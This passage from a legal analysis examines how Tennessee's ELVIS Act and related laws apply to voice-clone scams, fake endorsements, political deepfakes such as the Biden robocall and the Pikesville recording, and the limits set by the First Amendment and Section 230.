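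The matching rate may be higher partly because Barrington and colleagues used clips that each speaker had recorded with the same web tool, while Tang and Groh took theirs from different interviews, where a person's voice and microphone can vary. Both experiments suggest that a clone of a stranger's voice will fool many listeners.

Warning people to listen carefully may not help much. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested only 22 people, using scam-call scripts, and they did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

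None of these experiments recreates a scam call in which a grandmother hears a clone of her grandson's voice. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* cautions that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the speaker well, as she does. But she believes that her grandson is frightened and in jail, and she has no reason to suspect a clone, unlike someone comparing two recordings in a quiet room. The experiments also provide little evidence about her age group, since only six of the listeners in *VIPBench* said they were 65 or older.

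### One call, tested against each clause

Suppose a scammer clones a college student's voice from an online video and uses it to phone his grandmother in Memphis. Posing as her grandson, the scammer says he has been arrested and needs $9,000 for bail, and she sends the money by bank transfer. As in the bond scam, only the person whose voice was imitated, here the grandson, can sue under the ELVIS Act, so the grandmother cannot use it to recover her money.

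The grandson would first have to prove that the caller copied his voice. If nobody recorded the call, his grandmother's memory might be the only evidence of what the caller sounded like.

He would then need a clause that covers the call. The publication clause applies to anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a voice they know they have no permission to use. The caller transmitted the grandson's voice and knew he had not agreed, but only one person heard it, which may not count as "to the public."

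The grandson could argue that "to the public" applies only to "makes available", so transmitting his voice to one person is enough. The word "otherwise" counts against him, because it suggests that the earlier verbs are also ways of reaching the public. The tool clause also counts against him, because it has a similar list of verbs but leaves out "to the public". Under copyright law, which a court might use as a guide, a performance for a family and its usual social circle is generally not public. A court would probably conclude that one call to a grandmother is private.

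A robocall that played one person's cloned voice to thousands of households would be different, since the public would plainly have heard it. The case is harder when a fraudster makes thousands of calls but imitates a different grandchild each time, because each voice reaches only one family.

Tennessee's commercial-use clause requires the use to be "directed to any person other than such individual". The grandmother is such a person, so the gran's call needs no public audience. But the caller must also have used the voice for a listed purpose, and the only ones that might fit are "fundraising", "solicitation of donations" and purchases of goods or services.

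The caller was raising funds in the ordinary sense of the words, and money for a relative in trouble is a gift, much like a donation. The grandson's argument would be stronger if an accomplice had joined the call posing as a bail bondsman and asked for a fee, because the grandmother would then have been paying for a service, even though it did not exist. The 2024 deletion of "as an item of commerce" also helps his argument.

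However, people normally use "fundraising" and "donations" to describe charities and political campaigns, and the rest of the list concerns selling. Tennessee's telemarketing rules are even narrower. The state's *TN Do Not Call/Text Telemarketer FAQs* define a telephone solicitation as a call that encourages someone to buy, rent or invest in property, goods or services, which would exclude a plea for bail money. That definition does not control the ELVIS Act, which expressly includes donations, but it shows that "solicitation" can have a commercial meaning in Tennessee law. A ransom demand from a fake kidnapper who played the grandson's voice would be even less like a request for a donation.

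A court might also hesitate to accept the grandson's argument because it could turn the Act into a general law against pretending to be someone's relative. The commercial-use clause protects names as well as voices, so if asking for bail money satisfies the clause, a caller who said "Grandma, it's Tyler" in his own voice would also infringe Tyler's right of publicity. The grandson has a reasonable argument under this clause, but he could easily lose.

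The tool clause does not apply to the caller, who used a cloning tool but did not supply one.

### What the grandson and the grandmother would each receive

If the court accepted the grandson's argument, his actual damages would probably be close to zero, because nobody pays to use his voice. Tennessee courts use "actual damages" to mean compensatory damages. The *Defense Counsel Journal Damages Compendium* explains that a claimant must prove with reasonable certainty that some damage exists, but can estimate the amount. The grandson could ask for compensation for distress, although a court might decide that a property right protects only the economic value of his voice.

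The caller's profits are more promising. The Act lets the grandson recover any profits "attributable to" the unauthorised use, and the caller made $9,000, minus a few dollars for software. A court could attribute most or all of that money to the voice because it made the lie about an arrest believable, though the caller could argue that the money came from the lie itself.

The grandson could therefore win a sum equal to his grandmother's entire loss. She has a better claim to that money because it was hers, and she can sue the caller for fraud to recover it. If the caller repaid her first, he would have no profit left for the grandson to claim. But the Act would not require the grandson to give her the money if he collected it first.

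He might try to transfer his claim to her, but she would gain little, because the claim is doubtful and she can already sue the same caller for fraud.

If the grandson were in the armed forces, the Act's trebling rule would let him recover up to $27,000 plus attorney's fees. His grandmother's military service would make no difference, because the caller did not infringe her rights.

| | Grandson, under the ELVIS Act | Grandmother, under the ELVIS Act | Grandmother, for fraud |
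|---|---|---|---|
| Actual damages | Probably close to $0 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Caller's profits | Up to about $9,000 | $0 | Nothing beyond her $9,000 |
| Total if the grandson is a civilian | Up to about $9,000 | $0 | $9,000 |
| Total if the grandson is in active military service | Up to about $27,000, plus attorney's fees | $0 | $9,000 |

The grandmother could also ask for punitive damages for the fraud. She might also sue under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act, which allows treble damages in some cases, but she would have to persuade a court that a scam call counts as trade or commerce. In Wells v. Chattanooga Bakery, a Tennessee case about a photograph used in advertising, the claimant sued over the use of his image and also asked for treble damages and attorney's fees under that act.

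### Finding someone who can pay

To collect any of this money from the caller, the grandmother or her grandson would have to identify him, deliver court papers to him and find assets that a court could seize. If he ignored the lawsuit, the court could enter a default judgment, perhaps without any argument over what "donations" means, but they would still have to collect the money from him.

Many phone scammers work abroad. Call centres that pose as technical support or government agencies accounted for more than 80,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025, with losses of over $2.9 billion. In December 2025 Indian investigators, working with the FBI, arrested six people in Noida over a network that had cheated more than 600 Americans. Victims' reports of more than $48.7 million in losses encouraged the Indian authorities to pursue the case. A family that has lost $9,000 cannot pay for an investigation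 like that, and its complaint alone is unlikely to start one.

The name on the bank account that received the money is easier to find, but the account holder may be another victim. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer sent more than $1.3 million to what seemed to be a title company. The FBI traced the money and found that the account holder was the victim of a different scam. The fraudsters had told that person to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

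Reporting the transfer quickly may help the grandmother more than suing. If victims report soon enough, the bureau can ask banks to freeze the money before it moves again. It tried this in 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake. But these incidents averaged nearly $300,000, and only 642 had victims aged 60 or over, although that age group filed more than 200,000 complaints. The grandmother's chance of getting her $9,000 back is therefore probably far below 58%.

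Government action against scammers has also recovered little compared with reported losses. Since 2024 the FTC has obtained over $70 million for consumers under a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies, but people reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters in 2025 alone. The rule would not cover a caller who pretended only to be the victim's grandson.

The toolmaker is much easier to find than the caller, and may have money. But the tool clause probably does not cover a general-purpose cloning service, and even if it did, the grandson would recover very little. Barrington and colleagues report that ElevenLabs' instant cloning starts at $5 a month. If the caller paid $5, the toolmaker's profit from the clone was at most $5, which trebling would raise to $15. The grandmother's $9,000 went to the caller, and to recover it from the toolmaker she would need a different kind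 of claim, such as negligence.

Those who sued Lovo, ElevenLabs and Suno were performers and rights holders, not scam victims. A relative whose voice a scammer copied would rarely have enough at stake to hire a lawyer.

The phone company also played a part by transmitting the grandson's voice. Even if a court decided that the call was public, the publication clause would require proof that the company knew he had not authorised the use, and phone companies do not normally know what callers say. Regulators can sometimes punish a carrier when victims cannot. Lingo Telecom received a $1 million fine for transmitting the fake Biden robocalls, but victims do not receive any of the money because fines go to the government.

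The grandmother's bank did not use the grandson's voice, so he has no publicity claim against it. She may not have a good claim against it either. Federal rules on electronic payments mainly protect customers when someone else moves their money without permission, and she made this transfer herself. Bank payments accounted for the largest reported fraud losses in 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review. A law requiring banks to refund customers tricked into paying could therefore help people like her much more than a stronger right of publicity would.

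### Fake endorsements by celebrities and doctors

Publicity law fits scam advertisements much better than scam calls. The FBI describes fraudulent investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives as endorsements on social media. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020, according to the FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026). Investment scams account for most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, though many of them may have involved chatbots rather than cloned voices.

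Suppose a company selling a fake arthritis remedy clones the voice of a well-known Nashville doctor for an online advertisement. The company used her voice to promote a product, so the commercial-use clause applies. It also made the voice available to the public, so she has a claim under the publication clause if the company knew that she had not agreed. She can save a copy of the advertisement as evidence, which the grandson could not do with a phone call.

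She also has more ways to prove a loss. If drug companies have paid her for endorsements, those fees show what her voice is worth. If they haven't, she may be able to prove that patients left because they thought she was promoting a fake cure. She can claim the company's profits as well, which would be $60,000 if it made $30 on each of 2,000 bottles. A film star who normally charges $500,000 for an endorsement would have a still stronger case, because she could claim that amount even if the remedy hardly sold.

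The people who bought the remedy still have no claim under the Act. They would have to sue for fraud or under consumer protection law, probably over the price of a few bottles each. The doctor would not have to share the $60,000 with them, but she could protect future buyers by getting an injunction against the advertisement. An injunction would not help the grandmother, because the call ended before her grandson knew about it.

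But the company behind the advertisement may be as hard to find as the caller, and an anonymous seller abroad can ignore an injunction. The doctor may then have to turn to the platform that carried the advertisement, which may know who paid for it. She could argue under the Act's rule for advertising media that the platform should have known she had not agreed, but federal law may protect the platform from her claim.

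## What people impersonated in disinformation can recover

Someone who fakes a recording to mislead voters or ruin a colleague usually isn't selling anything, so most publicity laws, including Tennessee's before 2024, don't cover the recording. The ELVIS Act's publication clause fits much better because it requires no commercial purpose. It does require knowledge that the speaker had not authorised the recording, but whoever fabricated it can hardly deny knowing that.

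Two fakes from January 2024, one imitating President Biden and the other a high school principal in Maryland, suggest what such a claim would be worth. The ELVIS Act applied to neither, because both happened in other states before it took effect.

### The Biden robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 calls went out in a voice that sounded like Biden's. The message included one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although voting in the primary did not stop anyone from voting in November.

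Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls. He had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025). The magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that making it with ElevenLabs' software took him less than 20 minutes. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible within days, after the calls had gone out.

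The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined Kramer $6 million for using false caller ID information to deceive voters, not for cloning a voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled with the agency for $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and he could have faced decades in prison. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the state had held it in defiance of the national Democratic Party. A jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025.

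Three voters had more success in court. They and the League of Women Voters sued Kramer, Lingo and two other companies that had helped deliver the calls. League of Women Voters' *First Amended Complaint* (2024) names neither Carpenter nor ElevenLabs as a defendant. The three companies settled. Kramer never responded to the suit, so the voters asked for a default judgment.

In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), a magistrate judge calculated that each voter could recover $500 under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a federal law that restricts calls using artificial or prerecorded voices. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices. Two New Hampshire laws on political calls added $1,000 each. The magistrate judge recommended tripling the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly. In November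 2025 the district judge ordered Kramer to pay each voter $7,500 and banned him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country.

All three voters realised the call was fake, and all three voted. They could still recover money because the laws they used set a fixed sum for an unlawful call, whether or not the person who answers believes it. If all of the nearly 10,000 calls had led to successful claims under the federal law alone, Kramer would have owed close to $5 million before any tripling of damages.

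But Kramer said in December 2025 that he would not pay the voters or the FCC fine. The only large payment anyone has publicly agreed to make is Lingo's $1 million, which goes to the government.

Biden was not a party to the voters' suit. Under a law like Tennessee's, he would have had a strong claim of his own against Kramer, because thousands of households heard an imitation of a voice that almost any American would recognise. Kramer testified that he wanted to warn people about AI, but that motive would not be a defence under the Act unless one of its exemptions applied.

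Biden would have had trouble recovering damages on that claim. No market exists for recordings of a president telling his supporters to stay at home, and Kramer does not seem to have profited from the calls. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, so he could not easily show that the calls had caused him a loss. Carpenter earned $150, but he gave the recording to his client, not to the public.

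The Act's criminal provision might have added more. Kramer's defence depended on the status of the primary, but the Tennessee offence concerns the unauthorised use of a voice and does not require an election. A prosecutor could therefore have presented a simpler case, although the maximum sentence would have been just under a year in jail.

### The Pikesville principal

In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks in private. Police concluded that the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, had made it with AI. They said Darien was retaliating because Eiswert had begun investigating improper payments Darien had made to his roommate, a coach.

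Lake reported for CNN that angry callers overwhelmed the school's front desk and that Eiswert received threats of violence. The school system put him on leave and later moved him to a middle school. According to his lawsuit, his union's experts reported within 48 hours that the recording was at least substantially altered. Police did not arrest Darien until more than three months after the recording appeared.

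Darien was convicted of disturbing school operations, not of copying a man's voice. He entered an Alford plea, which means he accepted that prosecutors had enough evidence to convict him but did not admit guilt. A judge sentenced him to four months in jail.

In January 2025, according to The Baltimore Banner, Eiswert sued Darien, the school system, three of its officials and two teachers who had allegedly passed the recording on to students. His claims included defamation and negligent hiring, and he alleged that the school system had missed obvious lies on Darien's résumé and then refused to correct the record. He did not sue the maker of any AI tool. The case settled later that year. The Baltimore Banner found no terms in the court records, so it is not publicly known whether the school system paid him or how much.

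Under Tennessee's Act, Eiswert could have sued Darien for misusing his voice, but he would have needed to show that the voice was readily identifiable as his. His students and colleagues could have testified to that, though most people who heard the clip online had never heard him speak. Darien could also have argued that he emailed the recording to two teachers and that other people made it public. A court might not accept that argument from someone who expected the recording to spread.

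The claim against the teachers is more surprising because the publication clause, read literally, could make people liable for sharing a fake they honestly believed was real. In a defamation case, the teachers could argue that they reasonably believed the recording was real. That might not help under the publication clause, because it covers a person's actual voice as well as a simulation, and anyone who shares what they think is a secret recording presumably knows that the speaker did not agree to its release.

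For the same reason, Eiswert would not have had to prove that the recording was fake before asking a court to stop people from sharing it. That could have saved him months of argument about whether it was genuine. But a principal who really had made the remarks could ask for the same order, and the court would have to rely on the First Amendment or the exemption for news and comment to keep the Act from suppressing a true story.

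The Act would probably not have brought Eiswert much money, since his voice had no market price and Darien made no profit from the clip. It is unclear whether he could have recovered anything for distress or for the harm to his career. Darien was also unlikely to pay compensation, because by June 2026 he was in federal custody on unrelated charges. The school system could afford to pay, but Eiswert accused it of poor hiring and of failing to defend him, not of publishing his voice, and a publicity claim does not cover those complaints.

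The recording also harmed the assistant principal, Kathryn Albert, although it did not copy her voice. The speaker complains to a "Kathy", and the public soon decided that this was Albert. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, she says that people called her a racist, threatened her online and demanded her resignation. The Baltimore Banner reports that she is suing Darien, the school system and several current and former employees for defamation, invasion of privacy and negligent hiring. Tennessee's Act would not have helped her, because its publication clause does not protect names. Parents and students who believed the recording and felt betrayed or afraid would have had no publicity claim either.

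### Defamation and false light

Defamation law fits Eiswert's case better than Biden's. The recording falsely made Eiswert, a principal, sound like a bigot, which obviously damages his reputation. Biden could prove he never recorded the robocall, but its odd advice about a primary would not clearly disgrace him. Defamation plaintiffs in Tennessee generally have to prove actual harm to their reputation, according to The Tennessee Firefly's *Senator Blackburn Threatens Lawsuit Over Possible AI-Generated Attack Ad* (2026).

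Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This requirement defeats many politicians' claims, but it is much easier to meet against someone who fabricated a recording, because that person knows the speaker never said the words. It still protects most people who share the recording believing it is real.

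False light is a related claim over publicity that gives a false impression of someone that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The claimant does not have to show a damaged reputation. Tennessee's Supreme Court recognised the claim in West v. Media General Convergence (2001), while some states, including Texas and Florida, have rejected it. Biden might have done better with this claim, by arguing that any politician would find it highly offensive to be heard telling his own supporters not to vote. Eiswert could have brought it alongside defamation, although a court would not have awarded him damages twice for the same injury.

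| | Defamation | False light | Publication clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the recording have to be false or misleading? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What harm does the speaker have to show to establish liability? | Damage to reputation | A highly offensive false impression | None |
| What does the defendant have to know? | For public figures, that it was false or probably false; for private people, carelessness is usually enough | Similar to defamation in Tennessee, with the stricter rule also covering private people in matters of public concern | That the speaker did not authorise the use |
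| What can the speaker recover? | Money for lost reputation, distress and lost income | Money for distress and other proven harm | Actual damages and the defendant's profits; distress is uncertain |
| Can heirs sue over a fake made after the speaker's death? | No | No | Yes, for at least ten years |

A claim under the publication clause is therefore easier to win, but a person with no marketable voice would usually recover more for defamation. The clause is most useful when a fake does not insult the speaker. Suppose someone clones a retired senator's voice to endorse a candidate she likes but has chosen not to support publicly. The endorsement does not harm her reputation and may not be highly offensive, but she never agreed to it. If she had died five years earlier, a claim under the publication clause would be the only one of the three her family could bring.

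### Tennessee's rules for election deepfakes

Tennessee has a separate law for some political fakes, the Transparency for Deepfakes in Political Advertising Act, which passed both houses without a vote against it and took effect on July 1, 2026. It requires a warning on political communications that use a deepfake to show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. According to PRIA's *Tennessee HB 1513*, audio must include the words "This communication contains fake content impersonating speech that did not occur" at both the start and the end. A video must display a similar warning in large letters throughout.

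Incumbents have this protection all year, but other candidates have it only when someone distributes the communication within 120 days of the start of voting. The law does not ban labelled deepfakes. A broader bill would have banned deceptive deepfakes within 90 days of an election, but it failed in March 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 2214* (2026).

The duty falls on the people behind the advertisement. Internet providers and online hosts are not liable merely for carrying or storing a deepfake they did not create, and broadcasters, cable companies and streaming services are not liable for showing one in exchange for payment. A violation is a Class C misdemeanour, which in Tennessee carries at most 30 days in jail and a $50 fine.

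The candidate can also sue for damages and a court order. PRIA, which tracks legislation, describes this as a claim under the state's "deepfake remedies law", probably the civil part of the 2025 Preventing Deepfake Images Act. If so, a candidate might be able to claim that law's fixed sum of $150,000, much more than most people could expect under the ELVIS Act. The election law would not help someone like Eiswert, who was not running for office. A 2024 bill against defamatory synthetic media of any individual might have helped people in his position, but it stalled in a House subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *TN HB2340*.

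Misled voters cannot sue under the new law, though they can complain to a district attorney. They could also sue over a robocall under the federal law that the New Hampshire voters used, which applies in every state. That law covers phone calls, however, so someone misled by a fake recording on social media could not sue under it.

A label rule would probably also do little about someone like Kramer, who disguised where his calls came from and so was unlikely to begin and end them with a warning. Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued in *Testimony In Opposition to TN House Bill 1513* (2026) that if voters learn to expect labels on fakes, they may trust false material that has none. He thought politicians should correct the record themselves, which is reasonable in a long campaign but would not have helped much two days before a primary.

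Candidates began testing the law within weeks. In the Republican primary for Tennessee's 6th Congressional District, Van Hilleary ran an ad with AI-generated footage of his opponent, Johnny Garrett, shaking hands with drag queens. Garrett's ad used AI to show Hilleary's campaign bus driving into a swamp. Neither ad carried a warning, although Garrett had voted for the law as a state representative. According to NewsChannel 5's *AI political ads draw scrutiny in the Tennessee 6th Congressional District race*, both campaigns said the law did not apply to them because they were running for federal office, and the law does not specify whether it covers federal races.

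Tennessee's campaign finance bureau said enforcement in the race was not its job, so enforcement depended on a voter going to a district attorney or one candidate suing the other. In late July, WKMS's *Tennessee banned AI in political ads. Why candidates are using it anyway* (2026) found no record of a complaint. In Oregon, by contrast, the secretary of state's office opened an investigation after a complaint about AI advertisements in a congressional primary, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026).

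A July 2026 advertisement targeted Senator Marsha Blackburn, a co-sponsor of the NO FAKES Act who was running for governor of Tennessee. It showed an AI-generated woman resembling her celebrating with drug company executives, while a singer claimed that the executives had paid Blackburn to pass their bill. The group behind the advertisement had spent nearly $500,000 on airtime around Nashville, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026).

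Blackburn's lawyer threatened to sue for defamation and asked a district attorney to investigate a possible violation of the election law. The ELVIS Act would have been a weaker basis for a claim. The singing voice did not imitate Blackburn's, so she would have had to rely on her likeness, which the Act still defines in terms of commercial use. The advertisement's makers could also have called it satire. Even the election law might not cover the advertisement. McIsaac testified that the original bill applied to material that "realistically portrays" something that did not happen, and Axios described the image of Blackburn as obviously AI-generated.

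The advertisement left the air without a court ruling. Comcast and the advertising company Viamedia pulled it within a day of the lawyer's letter, Blackburn's spokesperson told the Nashville Scene. Eiswert had no such quick remedy, because anyone who had saved the Pikesville recording could post it again, whereas a few companies control the advertising slots on cable television.

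## Limits from free speech law and platform immunity

A claim that fits the ELVIS Act's wording can still fail because of federal law. The First Amendment limits how far Tennessee can penalise people for what they say, sing or publish, and Section 230 protects online services from many claims over what their users post. No court appears to have applied either defence to the Act. Coca-Cola raised the First Amendment against the Cash trust, but the parties ended that case before a ruling.

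### How courts weigh a voice against free speech

The Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case, Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting (1977). In 1972, an Ohio television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's 15-second human cannonball act at a county fair against his wishes and showed all of it on the news. The Court ruled 5–4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station from his claim. People who had watched the whole act at home had less reason to pay to see it, so the broadcast threatened his living.

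A record company can argue that a cloned song competes with the singer's own records in the same way. But the station used a real performance, while a clone usually produces a new one. The Court's reasoning is also of little help to a private person, who has no performances to sell.

*Zacchini* set no general test, so lower courts made their own. The best-known test comes from a 2001 California Supreme Court ruling against an artist who sold T-shirts bearing his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the drawing was transformative, meaning that the artist had added enough new expression to make the likeness raw material for something else. The drawing failed because, though skilful, it did little more than depict the Stooges. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-human worms.

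A convincing clone is likely to get little protection under this test. In 2011 a California appeals court let the band No Doubt continue its suit against the maker of *Band Hero*, a video game in which realistic copies of the band's members performed songs. The court held that the copies were not transformative because they showed the musicians doing what had made them famous. "Heart on My Sleeve" might get little protection for the same reason, although the song was new. A clone that makes a politician mock herself would get much more protection.

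The test disfavors realistic portrayals, which biographies and documentaries need. The Ninth Circuit took another approach in 2016, in a suit by an Army bomb-disposal expert who claimed that the film *The Hurt Locker* had used his life story without permission. The court treated California's publicity law, as applied to the film, as a restriction on the content of speech. Such a restriction must survive strict scrutiny, which requires the state to have a compelling reason for it and to use the means that restrict speech least. The soldier's claim failed under this standard.

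Federal courts in Tennessee follow the Sixth Circuit, which has mixed several tests for weighing publicity rights against free speech. In 2003 it ruled two to one for an artist who sold prints showing Tiger Woods at the Masters golf tournament. The majority weighed the creative content of the prints against Woods's financial interest, and also asked whether the prints were transformative. A judge with a voice-clone case could reasonably start from any of these tests, and the choice might decide the outcome.

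### What the Act's First Amendment phrase does

The Act's exemptions for news, parody and other uses apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment". This phrase may help the statute survive a constitutional challenge, because a court can dismiss a claim over a protected parody without striking down any part of the Act. Courts also generally prefer to read statutes to avoid conflict with the Constitution.

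However, the phrase gives speakers no protection beyond what the Constitution already provides, and leaves them to work out what that covers. For example, a comedian who clones the governor's voice to announce a fictional tax has to guess which test a Tennessee court would use and whether her use would pass it.

Wilson Sonsini suggests that the exemptions may not apply unless a federal court has already ruled that the type of use is protected. That seems too pessimistic, because the judge in the comedian's case, whether state or federal, can decide if the use is protected. Rothman worried about the cost of getting that ruling, but it might be lower in state court, where the comedian might use the Tennessee Public Participation Act. This 2019 law lets people sued over their speech ask for early dismissal and recover their legal fees if they succeed.

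The uncertainty matters more because violating the ELVIS Act can be a crime. Courts strike down criminal laws as vague if ordinary people cannot tell what they forbid. In 1996 the highest criminal court in Texas thought that an exception for constitutionally protected conduct would make a vague stalking law even vaguer, since citizens and police officers would have to be First Amendment scholars. Tennessee could answer that its basic prohibitions are clearer than the Texas law was. Someone who publishes a voice knowing that the speaker did not authorise it knows the main relevant facts.

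The phrase will probably do more to save the Act from being struck down than to tell anyone what they may publish.

### Whether the Act covers too much speech

Under the overbreadth doctrine, a court can strike down a law on its face, for everyone, if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The publication clause is the part of the Act most vulnerable to this challenge, because it can make people liable for sharing a genuine recording. Its wording covers a podcaster who plays a real recording of a mayor insulting voters, knowing that the mayor objects.

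The Supreme Court protected a similar broadcast in Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001). Someone had illegally intercepted a phone call between two teachers' union negotiators, and a radio host played the recording on air. The Court ruled that the host was not liable, because he had taken no part in the interception and the call concerned a public issue. If illegally intercepted speech can be protected, a court could hardly punish the podcaster just because the mayor had not consented.

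Critics of the tool clause can also argue that publishing a voice model is speech. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in Junger v. Daley that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The same protection may cover a voice model, although a file of trained numbers expresses less to a human reader than source code does. The government has more freedom to regulate what software does than what it expresses. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. The tool clause also targets function, which helps Tennessee.

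But the clause could reach tools that people use mainly for protected speech. A developer might build a program that imitates one senator so that her critics can parody her, and she will never authorise it. The Act's parody exemption applies to "the use of" a voice, so it might protect a customer's parody but not the developer, who supplied the program without using the voice. A court could avoid this result by reading "use" broadly or by applying the First Amendment directly.

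Supporters reply that the Constitution does not protect fraud or the taking of someone's identity to sell things. This answer is strong for the commercial-use clause, since states can ban misleading advertising, and for scam calls, where the caller lies to get money. It does not cover everything in the publication clause, because the podcaster has deceived nobody and sold nothing. The Constitution can protect even a knowing lie. In United States v. Alvarez (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals.

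Striking down the whole publication clause would still be drastic, because it has many valid uses, including against fabricated robocalls and fake recordings like the one in Pikesville. A court is more likely to leave the clause in place and refuse to apply it to particular speakers. In that case, the podcaster could still be sued but would not have to pay damages.

### What the rulings on election deepfakes add

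Recent challenges to state deepfake laws have mostly concerned elections, and the most detailed ruling involves a voice clone. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement, labelled as parody, in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said such a video should be illegal and soon signed two bills on election deepfakes. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page from the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

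One of the laws, AB 2839, prohibited realistic fakes that were likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances of election, or to undermine confidence in the result. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal district court for eastern California held that it violated the First Amendment. The law singled out speech about elections and punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. Mendez rejected California's comparison to fraud and defamation law, because fraud requires that someone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and defamation law compensates for actual harm rather than preventing likely harm.

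Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections and cited the Biden robocalls as an example of the danger. But he thought the state had less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to lies about when and where to vote, or to false speech that actually interfered with voting. It could also have relied on fact-checking or let only injured candidates sue. He also found the law too vague. At a hearing, the state's lawyers had declined to say whether Kohls's own video was illegal.

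Two more federal judges have since ruled the same way. In January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against deceptive political media without a disclaimer. The law let both the person shown and groups representing deceived voters sue (*The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez*). Park agreed that Hawaii had a compelling interest but found the law too broad (AEI, *Regulating Political Deepfakes*). In September a judge in Montana sided with a political committee accused of breaking the state's deepfake election law (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*). The dispute was over mailers showing three candidates with pride flags and pronoun buttons (KTVQ, *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, 2026).

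None of these decisions binds a court in Tennessee. Unlike the laws they concern, the ELVIS Act applies to every subject, not just elections, and to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. Mendez's biggest objection to California's law was that it let almost anyone who received a deceptive video sue. Under the ELVIS Act, only the person imitated, or someone holding rights from that person, can sue. Mendez also listed privacy claims and defamation among the less restrictive remedies that California already had, and the right of publicity grew out of privacy law.

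In other ways the Act is broader than the laws that failed. All three of those laws targeted deception, which the Act's publication clause does not require. The clause also applies all year, while the Hawaii and Montana laws applied only before elections. It is neutral on its face, but people rarely sue over fakes that flatter them, so in practice it would be used mostly against critics.

If Harris sued Kohls under the Act, the California ruling would help Kohls show that the First Amendment protected his parody. It would be much less help to someone like Steve Kramer, whose robocall was not recognisable as a joke. The rulings threaten the Act less than they threaten Tennessee's 2026 law requiring warnings on election deepfakes, which resembles the disclaimer rules in California and Hawaii. Mendez thought that requiring a disclaimer on a parody would "kill the joke".

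### Section 230 and state publicity claims

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects a defendant from a claim if three conditions are met. Lawyers for the social network X set them out in *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (Kurtzberg, Abrams and colleagues, 2026): the defendant provides an interactive computer service, such as a website; the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker; and the material comes from somebody else. A platform normally keeps this protection even if it knows that a post is unlawful.

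Mendez applied this test to California's other deepfake law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove certain election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report. In August 2025 he held that Section 230 overrode the law, because deciding whether to take down a user's post is a publisher's role. California appealed. As of August 2026, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no Ninth Circuit decision.

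A singer who sues a platform for leaving up a fake song is also challenging a decision not to remove content, so Section 230 would normally defeat her claim. Her best answer is the statute's exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". Federal appeals courts disagree about whether this exception covers state publicity law.

The Ninth Circuit held in Perfect 10 v. CCBill (2007) that Section 230's exception for intellectual property claims does not cover state publicity claims. Perfect 10, which published photographs of nude models, sued companies that provided hosting and payment services to websites it accused of stealing its pictures, partly under California's publicity law. The court read "intellectual property" to mean federal intellectual property, such as copyright and trademarks. It reasoned that state laws vary widely and that a service exposed to all of them would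 lose the protection Congress meant to give it.

In Hepp v. Facebook (2021), the Third Circuit ruled the other way by two votes to one. Karen Hepp, a television news presenter in Philadelphia, found that a security-camera photograph of her in a shop was appearing online, including in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The majority concluded that the word "any" did not limit the exception to federal law, and that a right to control the commercial value of one's identity was a kind of intellectual property. People can therefore bring such claims in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware.

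The Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Tennessee, does not appear to have ruled on the question. The Act's wording would help a claimant there because it calls a person's interest in their voice a "property right". By contrast, a federal judge in New York held in 2023 that Section 230 barred a model's claims against online retailers, because claims under that state's sections 50 and 51 concern privacy, not intellectual property. The Third Circuit's reading fits the word "any" better. It is less certain that a court would extend that reading to a private person whose voice has no commercial value, since Hepp's case was about the value of her identity.

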